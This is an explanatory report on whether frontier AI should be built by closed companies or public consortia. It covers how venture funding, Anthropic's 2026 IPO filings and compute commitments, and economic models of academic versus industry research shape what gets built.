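# Closed companies or public consortia: who should develop frontier AI, and how incentives shape what gets built

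## Who builds frontier AI, and the choices on offer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, writing software and working through a proof. At the end of 2026, private companies build almost all frontier models, fund them with private capital and keep the strongest ones closed. Many researchers and politicians, and some company leaders, argue that universities, public consortia or governments should build them instead, or at least alongside companies. The dispute is partly about values, but much of it is about how a developer's choice of what to build depends on who funds it and who can tell it to stop.

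Three American companies lead. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* listed Anthropic's model first of 74 on the testing firm's intelligence index, with a score of 65. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place with 61, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). All three models are closed, meaning that the owner keeps the weights private and outsiders can use the model only through the owner's service. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking its maker.

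Some developers publish their models' weights. The best of these open-weight models also come from companies, and they are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The real gap is probably longer, because companies may have had equally strong models in private earlier. The gap also depends on the test, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at half a year or slightly more for cybersecurity skills.

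### From universities to companies

Companies only recently overtook academics in producing the best AI models. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) covers 173 notable language and vision models from seven decades. Around 2012, when deep learning (training many-layered networks on examples) began to beat older methods, academics still produced most of the models with the best results. In 2022, company teams produced 25 such models and academic teams produced two.

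The main cause was compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) puts the growth in compute for the largest AI experiments at more than 300,000-fold in a decade, and few university budgets grow that fast. In early 2022, the largest language models that anyone could download for free were one to two orders of magnitude smaller than those inside companies. Access to government supercomputers did not close this gap. According to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), the largest model that an academic-led team had trained on unlabelled data was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. The team used the supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, but the model still took less than 1% of the compute used for industry's largest model.

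Public AI supercomputers have kept growing, but more slowly than company-owned ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that between 2019 and March 2025, the performance of the leading company-owned machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for those owned by governments and universities. At those rates, the gap widens nearly sixfold in five years. By March 2025, the largest known public machine, El Capitan in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI.

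Both money and people have moved toward industry. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) notes that in 2021 the US government gave a total of $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, about what Google spent on its subsidiary DeepMind alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At that price, the entire 2021 grant budget would pay for a handful of models. About 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight to industry, according to earlier work cited in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025).

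Stanford University's annual AI Index, the usual source for this figure, found that industry made 90% of notable models in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the share for 2025 at 91.6%, or 87 of 95 models. Of the other eight, five came from joint teams, one from academia and two from elsewhere. Among companies, OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

The research group Epoch AI picks the index's models by hand, for record results, historical importance or frequent citation. The index therefore leaves some models out, and a company that releases models often will have more entries than one that releases them rarely. This seems a minor problem at the frontier, because a university model that rivalled the best would be expensive and famous, and the curators would be unlikely to miss several of them. A more important qualification is that universities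 still do AI research, though they have lost the means to build the largest models. Houssard examined papers with published code in four branches of AI and found that purely academic teams still wrote most of them.

Chesterman and Loy also point out that important research outside universities has a long history, from the Manhattan Project to AT&T's Bell Labs. They think AI differs because it affects nearly every part of the economy and society, while talent, data and compute are concentrated in a few firms whose incentives favour profit. The shift in who builds AI does not show whether, or how far, profit pulls research away from the public interest, which is an empirical question.

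### Ownership, access and control

People who ask whether frontier AI should be closed or public are asking three questions: who owns and pays for the developer, who may use and inspect what it makes, and who can overrule its decisions. A developer can be public in one of these respects and closed in the others.

Amazon is owned by private shareholders, but anyone has been able to download the weights of its model Ergo since 1 December 2026. Outsiders had no vote on the release, and Amazon has now lost much of its own control over the model because a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them. Bengio and colleagues stress that the host of a closed model can push a fix to every user at once, while the maker of an open-weight model has to rely on others to install it. Opening a model therefore widens access but reduces everyone's control over it, and the same would be true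 if a government had built it.

The Manhattan Project was the opposite. American taxpayers paid for it and the government owned it, but most members of Congress did not know it existed. El Capitan, a public machine, is a milder present-day case. It sits in a nuclear weapons laboratory and mostly does classified work, so a citizen who helped pay for it has no more access to it than to Colossus.

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They released it in 2025 with its weights, its code and a full account of its training data. Public bodies funded the model and anyone can inspect it, but the universities, rather than the people who have access to it, still decide what to train next.

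Ownership can be hard to classify as private or public. China's leading developers are mostly companies, and private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. But Lynch (2026) explains in *Inside the AI Index* that this comparison probably understates Chinese spending, because the state also invests through guidance funds, which put an estimated $912 billion into many industries between 2000 and 2023. A company with such a fund among its shareholders is partly state-backed.

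Access comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues list seven, from models that outsiders cannot touch at all, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to a complete release without restrictions. Three terms cover most of what matters here:

- A **closed model** is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's service.
- An **open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its data and training code may still be secret, and often are.
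- A **fully open model** comes with its weights, its code, and its training data or a full account of them.

The last two differ more than the label "open source" suggests. With weights alone, a researcher can run a model, modify it and probe it for flaws, but cannot check what went into it or train it again. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI counts, 80 had their training code withheld and only four had it released as open source. Companies are also disclosing less. Lynch reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they reveal about data, compute, risks and use, fell from 58 points to 40 in a year.

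A consortium is a group of universities, states or firms that pool money, compute and staff under shared governance. Public AI is publicly funded, accountable to the public and open to general use. It must meet all three conditions, so the term excludes AI from a secret state laboratory or from a company that gives its weights away.

### Capability and benefit

Most of the argument about incentives depends on a suspicion that developers pursue general capability when they should pursue societal benefit. The two are easy to confuse, partly because only capability has a good measure.

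General capability means how well a model performs across a wide range of tasks. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* merges many benchmarks into one scale, which lets researchers rank models from different years together. This works tolerably well, but a high score does not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index. Scores also depend on which tasks researchers choose. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from the fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, finance and quantitative trading. They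 deliberately left out government, reasoning that AI's impact is uneven and that many tasks do not justify the price of a top model. That is sensible for tracking where companies will buy frontier models, but it means that a measure of capability can have commercial demand built into it.

Societal benefit means the gains from AI minus the harms, counted over everyone it affects, including people who aren't customers. No benchmark measures this. The closest thing to a total is an estimate, reported by Lynch, that generative AI tools were worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, which covers only users in one country. Lynch also reports that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since 2024, and that training a single model, xAI's Grok 4, emitted an estimated 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. It is unclear how much of the fall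 in employment AI caused. Even if that were known, combining lost jobs and carbon with consumer value would require putting prices on them, which people disagree about, and deciding whether a gain to one group makes up for a loss to another. Benefits also arrive late. A laboratory can learn a model's benchmark score within days of training, while the value of a new drug may take a decade to appear.

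Economists have two concepts for the gap between what is good for a developer and what is good for everyone. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller ignore it. If a company sells a model to a client who uses it to flood a town with fraudulent messages, the harm to the town appears in neither party's accounts. Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that its developer can capture as income. Suppose a model for finding antibiotics would cost $100 million to build, produce $1 billion of better health, and earn its maker $50 million. Appropriability is 5%, and a company that watches its costs will decline the project even though society's net gain would be nine times the amount spent. A public funder who counts the health gains would accept it. Chesterman and Loy give languages with little digital text and rare diseases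 as real examples of such areas.

Appropriability and externalities overlap but differ. If a customer would gladly have paid ten times the price, appropriability is lower because the seller captures less of the product's value. There is still no externality, since the customer is a party to the deal.

### Five arrangements

Current proposals take five basic forms, which differ in ownership, access and control. In all five, the law can also overrule the developer, at least in principle.

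| Arrangement | Who owns it and pays | Who may use and inspect its models | Who can overrule its managers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed company | Shareholders and other investors | Customers use them; outsiders inspect what the company allows | Board and shareholders | Google DeepMind |
| Mission-bound company | Investors, under a charter with a stated public purpose | Usually the same as for a closed company | Board and, in some cases, a mission guardian | Anthropic, OpenAI |
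| Open developer | A company or a non-profit | Anyone can download the weights, sometimes the data and code | Its own board, until release | Moonshot; the Allen Institute for AI |
| Public or academic consortium | Members and public funders | Depends on its rules; often everyone | Members jointly, and funders through their grants | The Apertus team |
| State-owned project | Taxpayers, through a government | Whomever the government admits | Ministers, and a legislature that knows about it | None known at the AI frontier; the Manhattan Project is the familiar precedent |

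A mission guardian is a body, such as a foundation or trust, with power over a company to protect its stated purpose. Mission-bound companies are often public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' interests.

Real organisations can fit more than one row. OpenAI sells closed models, but in August 2025 it also released two open-weight ones, its first since 2019. A state could publish everything its laboratory makes, and a consortium could keep its best model for members. Some public schemes fit no row because they supply compute and leave others to build the models. The US National AI Research Resource pilot and Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer give researchers access to shared machines, which helps university groups study models or train modest ones but doesn't create a public developer at the frontier.

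## How frontier companies are financed and what investors expect

Closed and mission-bound companies both depend on investors who want a profit. Investors rarely pick research projects, but they influence what a company builds, mainly through what evidence they want to see before they provide more money, and when they want to see it.

### From venture fund to stock market

A start-up's first large sum usually comes from a venture capital fund. The fund's managers collect money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, buy shares in young companies, and have to return the proceeds when the fund closes, typically after about ten years. A company that the fund invests in during its third year therefore has around seven years to be sold or listed on a stock market. In practice the company has to show progress sooner, because the managers start raising their next fund after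 a few years and need rising valuations to show investors.

Most start-ups disappoint, so a few very large successes have to make up for the rest. Suppose a $1 billion fund puts $50 million into each of 20 companies, and its backers want to triple their money. If ten companies fail and nine double the investment, the fund has $900 million. The last company must then return $2.1 billion, which is 42 times what the fund paid. The managers don't know in advance which company that will be, so they want each one to have some chance of returning that much. For a young company, a capable team and a believable account of a huge market may be enough to persuade them. Such returns do happen. The University of Michigan turned an early $20 million stake in OpenAI into $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

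Investors fund a company in rounds, each covering perhaps a year or two of work. Before the money runs out, the company must show enough progress to justify a higher share price. An AI company might show a working model first, then paying customers, then fast revenue growth. Funding in rounds limits an investor's losses from a bad choice, since the investor can refuse to join the next round.

By Anthropic's last private round, in May 2026, revenue was the main evidence for investors. The company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*, and announced that its annualised revenue (roughly, a recent month's sales times twelve) had passed $47 billion. The venture firm Sequoia was among the lead investors, but the group also included the asset managers Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, and Singapore's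 state-owned investors GIC and Temasek. A stock market listing was in prospect, and all of them must have expected a return smaller than 42-fold, since a 42-fold return would have made Anthropic worth about $40 trillion.

Cloud companies attach more specific conditions. They may invest credits for their own data centres, or put cash into a company that has promised to buy compute from them, so that much of the money comes back. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the terms for Amazon and Google. Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares under an April 2026 agreement and offered up to $15 billion more, which it releases in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Google bought about $10 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, with the offer open until December 2030. Anthropic can draw on Google's offer only if it meets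 conditions in its compute contracts and targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. To get the rest of the money, Anthropic therefore has to increase its sales and compute capacity, but Zinner mentions no condition on what that capacity is used for.

The last step is a stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), which gives early investors a market to sell in. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At that price, those who invested in May had a paper gain of roughly 50% in six months.

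Few of them could have cashed out in the offering itself. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier, shows existing holders selling less than 3% of the shares on offer. Staff could sell a tenth of their holdings on the first trading day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Everyone still holding shares has a reason to care about the price over the following months. The company must also now publish results every quarter, whereas investors used to assess it privately every year or so.

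### What Anthropic's accounts show

An American company that wants to list its shares must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times in November.

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*. It had therefore used up a net total of less than $10 billion of the money it had raised. Most of the capital, $110.8 billion, came in during the first half of 2026. Revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating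 profit of $974 million.

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% and the company made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays on long ones, and $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

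The headline net loss is much larger but much less informative, because most of it is an accounting adjustment. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for nine months, including a $94 billion adjustment. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares. When its valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

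Research and development takes most of Anthropic's spending. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that it cost $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports only $8.95 billion of compute for all purposes, so Kahn's description of the $9.7 billion as computing costs can't be quite right. The figure presumably includes staff. Anthropic spent about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on developing models and products.

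By 10 November Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, a year's sales would come to about $68 billion, which would not quite cover the $70.7 billion, even before staff costs.

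Some of the contracts are firmer than others. Zinner lists the terms of four of them as they stood in the October filing:

| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract, or for capacity it never delivers |
| Google | About $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
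| Amazon | $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in early 2027 |

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises. About 80% of first-half revenue came from usage charges, and Kahn notes that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in the filing: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained that the company must order compute years before it knows the demand, so it plans for a scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. That is sensible, but even a 10th-percentile forecast may assume a lot of growth when it is made during tenfold annual growth.

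OpenAI's reported finances look weaker than Anthropic's. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic made an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue in the same quarter, though the two may adjust differently. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The gap in sales between the companies is smaller than it looks, because they count revenue differently. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, and that a widely reported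 figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had been adjusted to match that method.

### What a valuation demands

Investors who buy into a company at a given price are betting on its future profits, and a rough, illustrative calculation shows how large those have to be. Suppose investors want the $965 billion valuation of May 2026 to grow by 10% a year for five years, which is a modest return for a risky company. The company would then have to be worth about $1.55 trillion. If the stock market values it at 25 times yearly earnings, it would need to earn about $62 billion a year.

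- Value needed after five years: $965 billion × 1.10⁵ ≈ $1,554 billion
- Yearly profit needed: $1,554 billion ÷ 25 ≈ $62 billion

The example ignores dividends and new shares. Selling new shares spreads the same profit over more owners, so the real target is probably higher.

The research firm PitchBook (2026) used a different approach and concluded that the same valuation requires $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, with 40% to 50% left after the direct costs of serving customers. A profit of $62 billion would be 14% to 18% of that revenue, so the two estimates are fairly consistent. Both imply yearly sales five to seven times Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

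Anthropic's offer price valued it at $1.5 trillion, close to the example's five-year target after only six months. For investors to earn 10% a year for another five years from that price, the company would need about $97 billion in annual profit. A table of past listings by the trade publication R&D World gives some sense of how much growth investors expect. Amazon and Facebook each listed at about 28 times the previous year's revenue, and SpaceX at 95 times. Anthropic's multiple is about 326, or 22 based on its third-quarter sales rate.

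The multiple of 25 could also change. If the market paid only 15 times earnings, the company in the first example would need $104 billion of profit rather than $62 billion. Investors had reasons to reconsider such multiples in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology shares, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about how companies would finance AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reports that chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October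 and November.

Anthropic's record listing came two weeks after the worst day of the sell-off. Investors were evidently still willing to fund a company they saw as a leader, so the sell-off is weak evidence that capital for frontier AI is running out. It does show that funding terms can change within weeks for companies whose compute contracts run for years.

A profit target of this size narrows the choice of products. A product that earns $100 million a year would be a success at most software firms, but it would take 620 of them to earn $62 billion. The hypothetical antibiotics model described earlier would add very little to that total. The money has to come from customers with very large budgets, and the largest budget in most companies is payroll. Anthropic's growth from selling coding tools to businesses fits this pattern. Franzen reports that about 250 customers spent at least $10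 million each in a year, and that the company hopes to deploy millions of copies of its model Claude on assignments that last for weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core business plan as using AI to speed up AI research, and notes Anthropic's warning that rivals will beat it if it fails at this.

Companies have a financial reason to build one general model rather than many specialised ones, because they pay for training once and can sell the result to everyone. This partly helps small markets, since a hospital or a charity can use an existing general model for the price of the compute plus a margin. But such users are much less likely to get a model, a dataset or a programme of experiments designed for them.

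### The case for private capital

The main argument for leaving frontier AI to companies is that nobody else has raised as much money for it. Anthropic's financing in the first half of 2026 was about 74 times what the US government gave to non-defence academic AI research in all of 2021. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the years differ and a government could decide to spend far more. But it would have to persuade a legislature to put tens of billions into one uncertain technology ahead of hospitals and roads, while companies can attract investors by offering them the profits. If frontier AI really requires this much capital, a rule that removed the profits would also remove most of the money, and any benefits from the models would arrive later or not at all.

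Private companies can also raise and spend money quickly. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May and $81.3 billion in November. When it ran short of compute, it paid a steep premium for more and accepted an operating loss as a result. A public body that had to invite tenders and justify the cost to auditors would have found this very hard, though the auditors might well have been right to object.

Pay also matters because few people know how to train a frontier model, and they can choose where to work. Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on staff in six months, and its employees also own shares that rose steeply in value. A university or national laboratory might match the salaries of a few people, but it has no shares to offer.

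Private investors are also willing to fund companies that lose money and may fail. Anthropic lost about $7.7 billion in 2025 on $4.6 billion of revenue, and its investors then gave it more money. A minister with the same results might have lost office that year. If the company had collapsed, most of the loss would have fallen on people who had chosen the risk and could spread it over many other investments.

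This last advantage has weakened as the sums have grown. Michigan is a public university, and Singapore's state funds invest on behalf of its government, so some of the money at risk was always public. Since the listing, pension savers can own Anthropic shares without having chosen to. Anthropic's suppliers are building data centres in reliance on its promises of $900.9 billion, while its quarterly sales are about $17 billion. If Anthropic did not keep those promises, lenders, chip makers and electricity companies that never bought its shares would lose money too.

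### Do investors prefer short and narrow projects?

In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020), economists Lerner and Nanda credit venture capital with many of the world's most influential companies, but argue that it suits only a narrow band of technologies. Staged funding works best when investors can find out quickly, and for little money, whether an idea is any good. Software fits this pattern, but new materials and energy sources often don't, because it can take years and a full-size plant to find out whether they work. Lerner and Nanda also worry that a few investors steer a large share of the money.

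Budish, Roin and Williams tested for a bias against long projects in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), using cancer drugs. A company normally files for a patent before it starts clinical trials, so a longer trial leaves fewer years to sell the drug without competition. Trials that measure survival take longest in patients with early-stage cancer, because those patients live longer. Companies do favor research on late-stage disease, as this would predict, but less so where regulators accept an earlier sign that a drug works, such as a change in blood counts. This suggests that the delay itself discourages them. The economists estimated that American patients diagnosed in a single year lost about 890,000 years of life because of the resulting lack of research.

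Frontier AI seems to be a bad fit for this theory of short-termism. Investors put billions into Anthropic and OpenAI long before either had made a profit, and some of Anthropic's contracts run to 2045.

But while investors have been very patient about losses, the evidence they relied on arrived every few months. Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold in 2024 and again in 2025, so its investors had a strong new signal at every round. Amazon's money comes in steps tied to capacity, and Google's depends on the last twelve months of sales. Lerner and Nanda's account predicts this pattern. A project that loses money for ten years but doubles its sales every six months can raise capital, whereas one that will produce a single decisive result in year ten probably can't, even if the result would be worth more.

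The argument about patents applies less directly to AI companies, which rely more on secrecy and speed than on patents. But they also have a limited time to charge a premium for any one model, because open-weight models are only months behind. This favors uses that customers can adopt within weeks. The effect is weaker for products that can switch to a newer model when one comes out, and a company that expects to stay ahead can plan beyond the life of one model.

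Anthropic's financing gives reason for concern about concentration. Google owns part of Anthropic, sells it compute and competes with it through Gemini, and the other large cloud companies are both shareholders and suppliers. Investors' formal power is limited, since Anthropic's founders hold just over half of the votes on most shareholder matters. But with $900.9 billion of commitments and $131.7 billion in cash at the end of June, the founders still need continued funding from customers and markets.

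None of these accounts can show whether private investors fund too narrow a range of projects. Investors chose to fund Anthropic and OpenAI, and any bias in their choices would show up mainly among the projects they turned down.

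## How funding and commercial pressure steer research

Anthropic's backers attach conditions to sales and compute capacity, but they don't choose experiments. Inside a company, managers make the final decision about which experiments to run. They may let researchers pick their own problems, but they can move them onto a product next month. In a university, the head of a research group normally picks the question and the method, and a dean has little power to change either. That freedom is also limited, because the work needs funding, referees have to accept it, and a committee has to promote the people who did it.

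### Why firms underfund basic research

The usual economic argument for public research comes from Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962). Basic research produces knowledge that others can use without paying for it. If a laboratory works out why a common training method sometimes fails, every AI developer can save money, but the laboratory can't charge them once they know the explanation. Firms therefore capture little of the value of basic research, which economists call low appropriability, and do less of it than would be worthwhile for society.

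In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) accept this argument but find it incomplete. Firms carried out more than 22% of American basic research between 1993 and 1997, so they evidently expect to profit from some of it. The difficulty of capturing the returns from research is a reason for a government to fund it, but doesn't explain why universities should do the work, since the government could pay a company instead. They explain the role of universities by who controls the research. Academics accept lower pay in return for choosing their own work, while firms pay more and decide what their researchers work on.

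### When should a firm take over a project?

In the model, a project has several stages and yields a product worth V only if every stage succeeds. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative approach, which does not advance the project. Scientists learn which approach they prefer only after seeing the problem, and with probability α they prefer the practical one. Having to take the approach they like less costs them z, measured in money.

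A university lets scientists choose the approach they prefer, so it can hire them for R, the wage they could earn in another profession. A firm can't credibly promise the same freedom, because the owner can always buy equipment that suits only the practical approach. Scientists expect this and ask for R + (1 − α)z. The firm gets the practical approach every time in return for the higher wage.

Let Π be the value of the project if the current stage succeeds. The expected value of running the stage is then:

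- In a firm: pΠ − R − (1 − α)z
- In a university: αpΠ − R

The difference between the firm's payoff and the university's is (1 − α)(pΠ − z), so the firm does better whenever pΠ > z. Giving orders only matters when the scientist would otherwise have worked on something else, which happens with probability 1 − α. In those cases the firm gains pΠ but has to pay the scientist z in compensation. Since Π rises as a project nears completion, universities should do the early stages and firms the late ones.

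As an illustration, take a $10 million product with five stages, each of which has a 50% chance of success under the practical approach. An academic costs $100,000 per stage and would choose that approach nine times in ten. Unwelcome work costs the scientist $1 million (a deliberately high figure), so a firm has to pay $200,000. Working backwards from the last stage gives these values, in thousands of dollars:

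| Stage | Value if the stage succeeds | Expected value in a firm | Expected value in a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 4,800 | 4,400 |
| 4 | 4,800 | 2,200 | 2,060 |
| 3 | 2,200 | 900 | 890 |
| 2 | 900 | 250 | 305 |
| 1 | 305 | −48 | 37 |

The firm should take over at stage 3, because half of $2.2 million is more than $1 million. At stage 2 the same calculation gives only $450,000, so the university should keep the project. No firm would start at stage 1 because it would expect a loss.

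The paper's general formula for the takeover point seems to contain a slip. It subtracts the firm's wage for the current stage, although the comparison with z already includes that wage. In this example the formula gives $900,000 for stage 3, which would wrongly delay the takeover to stage 4. The correct figure is $1.1 million, which matches the paper's stage-by-stage rule.

In the model, a firm can also take over too early. At stage 2 a firm would expect to make $250,000, so it would want to buy the project, and a university's licensing office might be happy to sell. Selling at that stage would reduce the project's expected value at the outset from about $37,000 to $12,500. Aghion and colleagues give another example, in which the number of scientists can vary and academic labour is free. The best plan in that case keeps the first three of eight stages in a university. If a firm buys the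 project after the first stage instead, the chance of ever getting a product falls from 7.8% to 4.4%, because the firm hires only about two scientists for the next stage.

They then suppose that scientists who stray from their project sometimes start valuable new lines of research. A firm paying private-sector wages would lose money on these lines because they are so far from a product, so it forbids straying. The firm should now take over only when pΠ exceeds z plus the expected value of the lost lines. They cite suggestive evidence that firms stick to narrow paths, from a study that followed 49 venture-backed companies from their first business plans until three years after listing. Only one changed its core business. This is weak support, because companies that reached the stock market had less reason to change than those that failed.

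Real firms are less strict than those in the basic model. 3M and Google, for example, have let some employees spend a day a week on their own ideas. The model can explain this if managers must work to understand a project before they can direct it. That work is more worthwhile when a large payoff is close, so a firm should give its researchers less freedom as their project gets closer to market.

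How much of this applies to AI depends on the size of the pay gap and on research costs other than pay. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of biologists with several job offers, which found that jobs without research freedom paid roughly 20–30% more. In the basic model, a university can sustain an earlier stage than a firm only if αz > R. With a pay gap of 25%, academics must choose the practical approach more than 80% of the time without being told to. That is a demanding condition, though the required share is lower if the other approaches they choose are sometimes valuable.

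The model also leaves out compute. If every stage needs compute costing c, whoever runs it, the condition becomes αz > R + c. An academic who works on something else now wastes compute as well as a salary, and a low salary no longer makes up for it. This extension, which isn't in the paper, suggests that the case for universities is strongest where people are the main cost, as in theory or experiments on small models, and much weaker for training frontier models.

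### Which problems companies choose

If firms favour work that pays off soon, their papers should cover a narrower range of topics than academic ones. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tested this in *A narrowing of AI research?*, using AI papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review. They used software to sort the papers by topic, then measured how evenly the topics were covered. Variety had stopped growing, and papers with company authors were less varied and more influential than academic ones. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needed a lot of data and compute, and did less work on other AI methods, ethical and social effects, and applications in areas such as health.

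Klinger and colleagues worried that the field would commit to one design before anyone knew its faults. Markets can cause this because each user of a technology makes it more attractive to the next, and because no single firm gets the full benefit of keeping an alternative available. Deep learning went on to produce far better systems than its critics expected in 2020, so concentrating on it looks like a good bet in hindsight. But variety protects against the chance that the favored design fails, and one good outcome doesn't prove that this protection was worthless. Research on a narrow range of topics can also still be original. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists an earlier study in which papers by company teams were more likely to be disruptive, meaning roughly that later researchers cite them in place of the work they built on.

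Houssard found a similar pattern in 9,253 papers with published code. Academic teams covered more topics, while papers with at least one company author combined topics in more conventional ways. Mixed teams of academics and company researchers chose topics much like those of company-only teams. The company partner may set the agenda, or academics may seek a company partner when they already want to work on a topic that needs company resources. The data can't separate these explanations.

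The measurements most relevant to societal benefit concern safety research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject. Company research concentrated on work that developers do before release, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended. Academics had far more influence in research on bias.

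Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with risky uses and effects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. With each paper divided among its authors' institutions, such papers made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The gap comes entirely from medicine and misinformation, although the study presents the results as severe neglect by companies. The universities published 106 papers on those two topics and the companies 17. In the other six areas combined, the shares were about equal, at 3.5% for the companies and 3.2% for the universities. On factual and coding errors, the companies published 24 papers and the universities 28, although the universities had more than twice as many papers overall.

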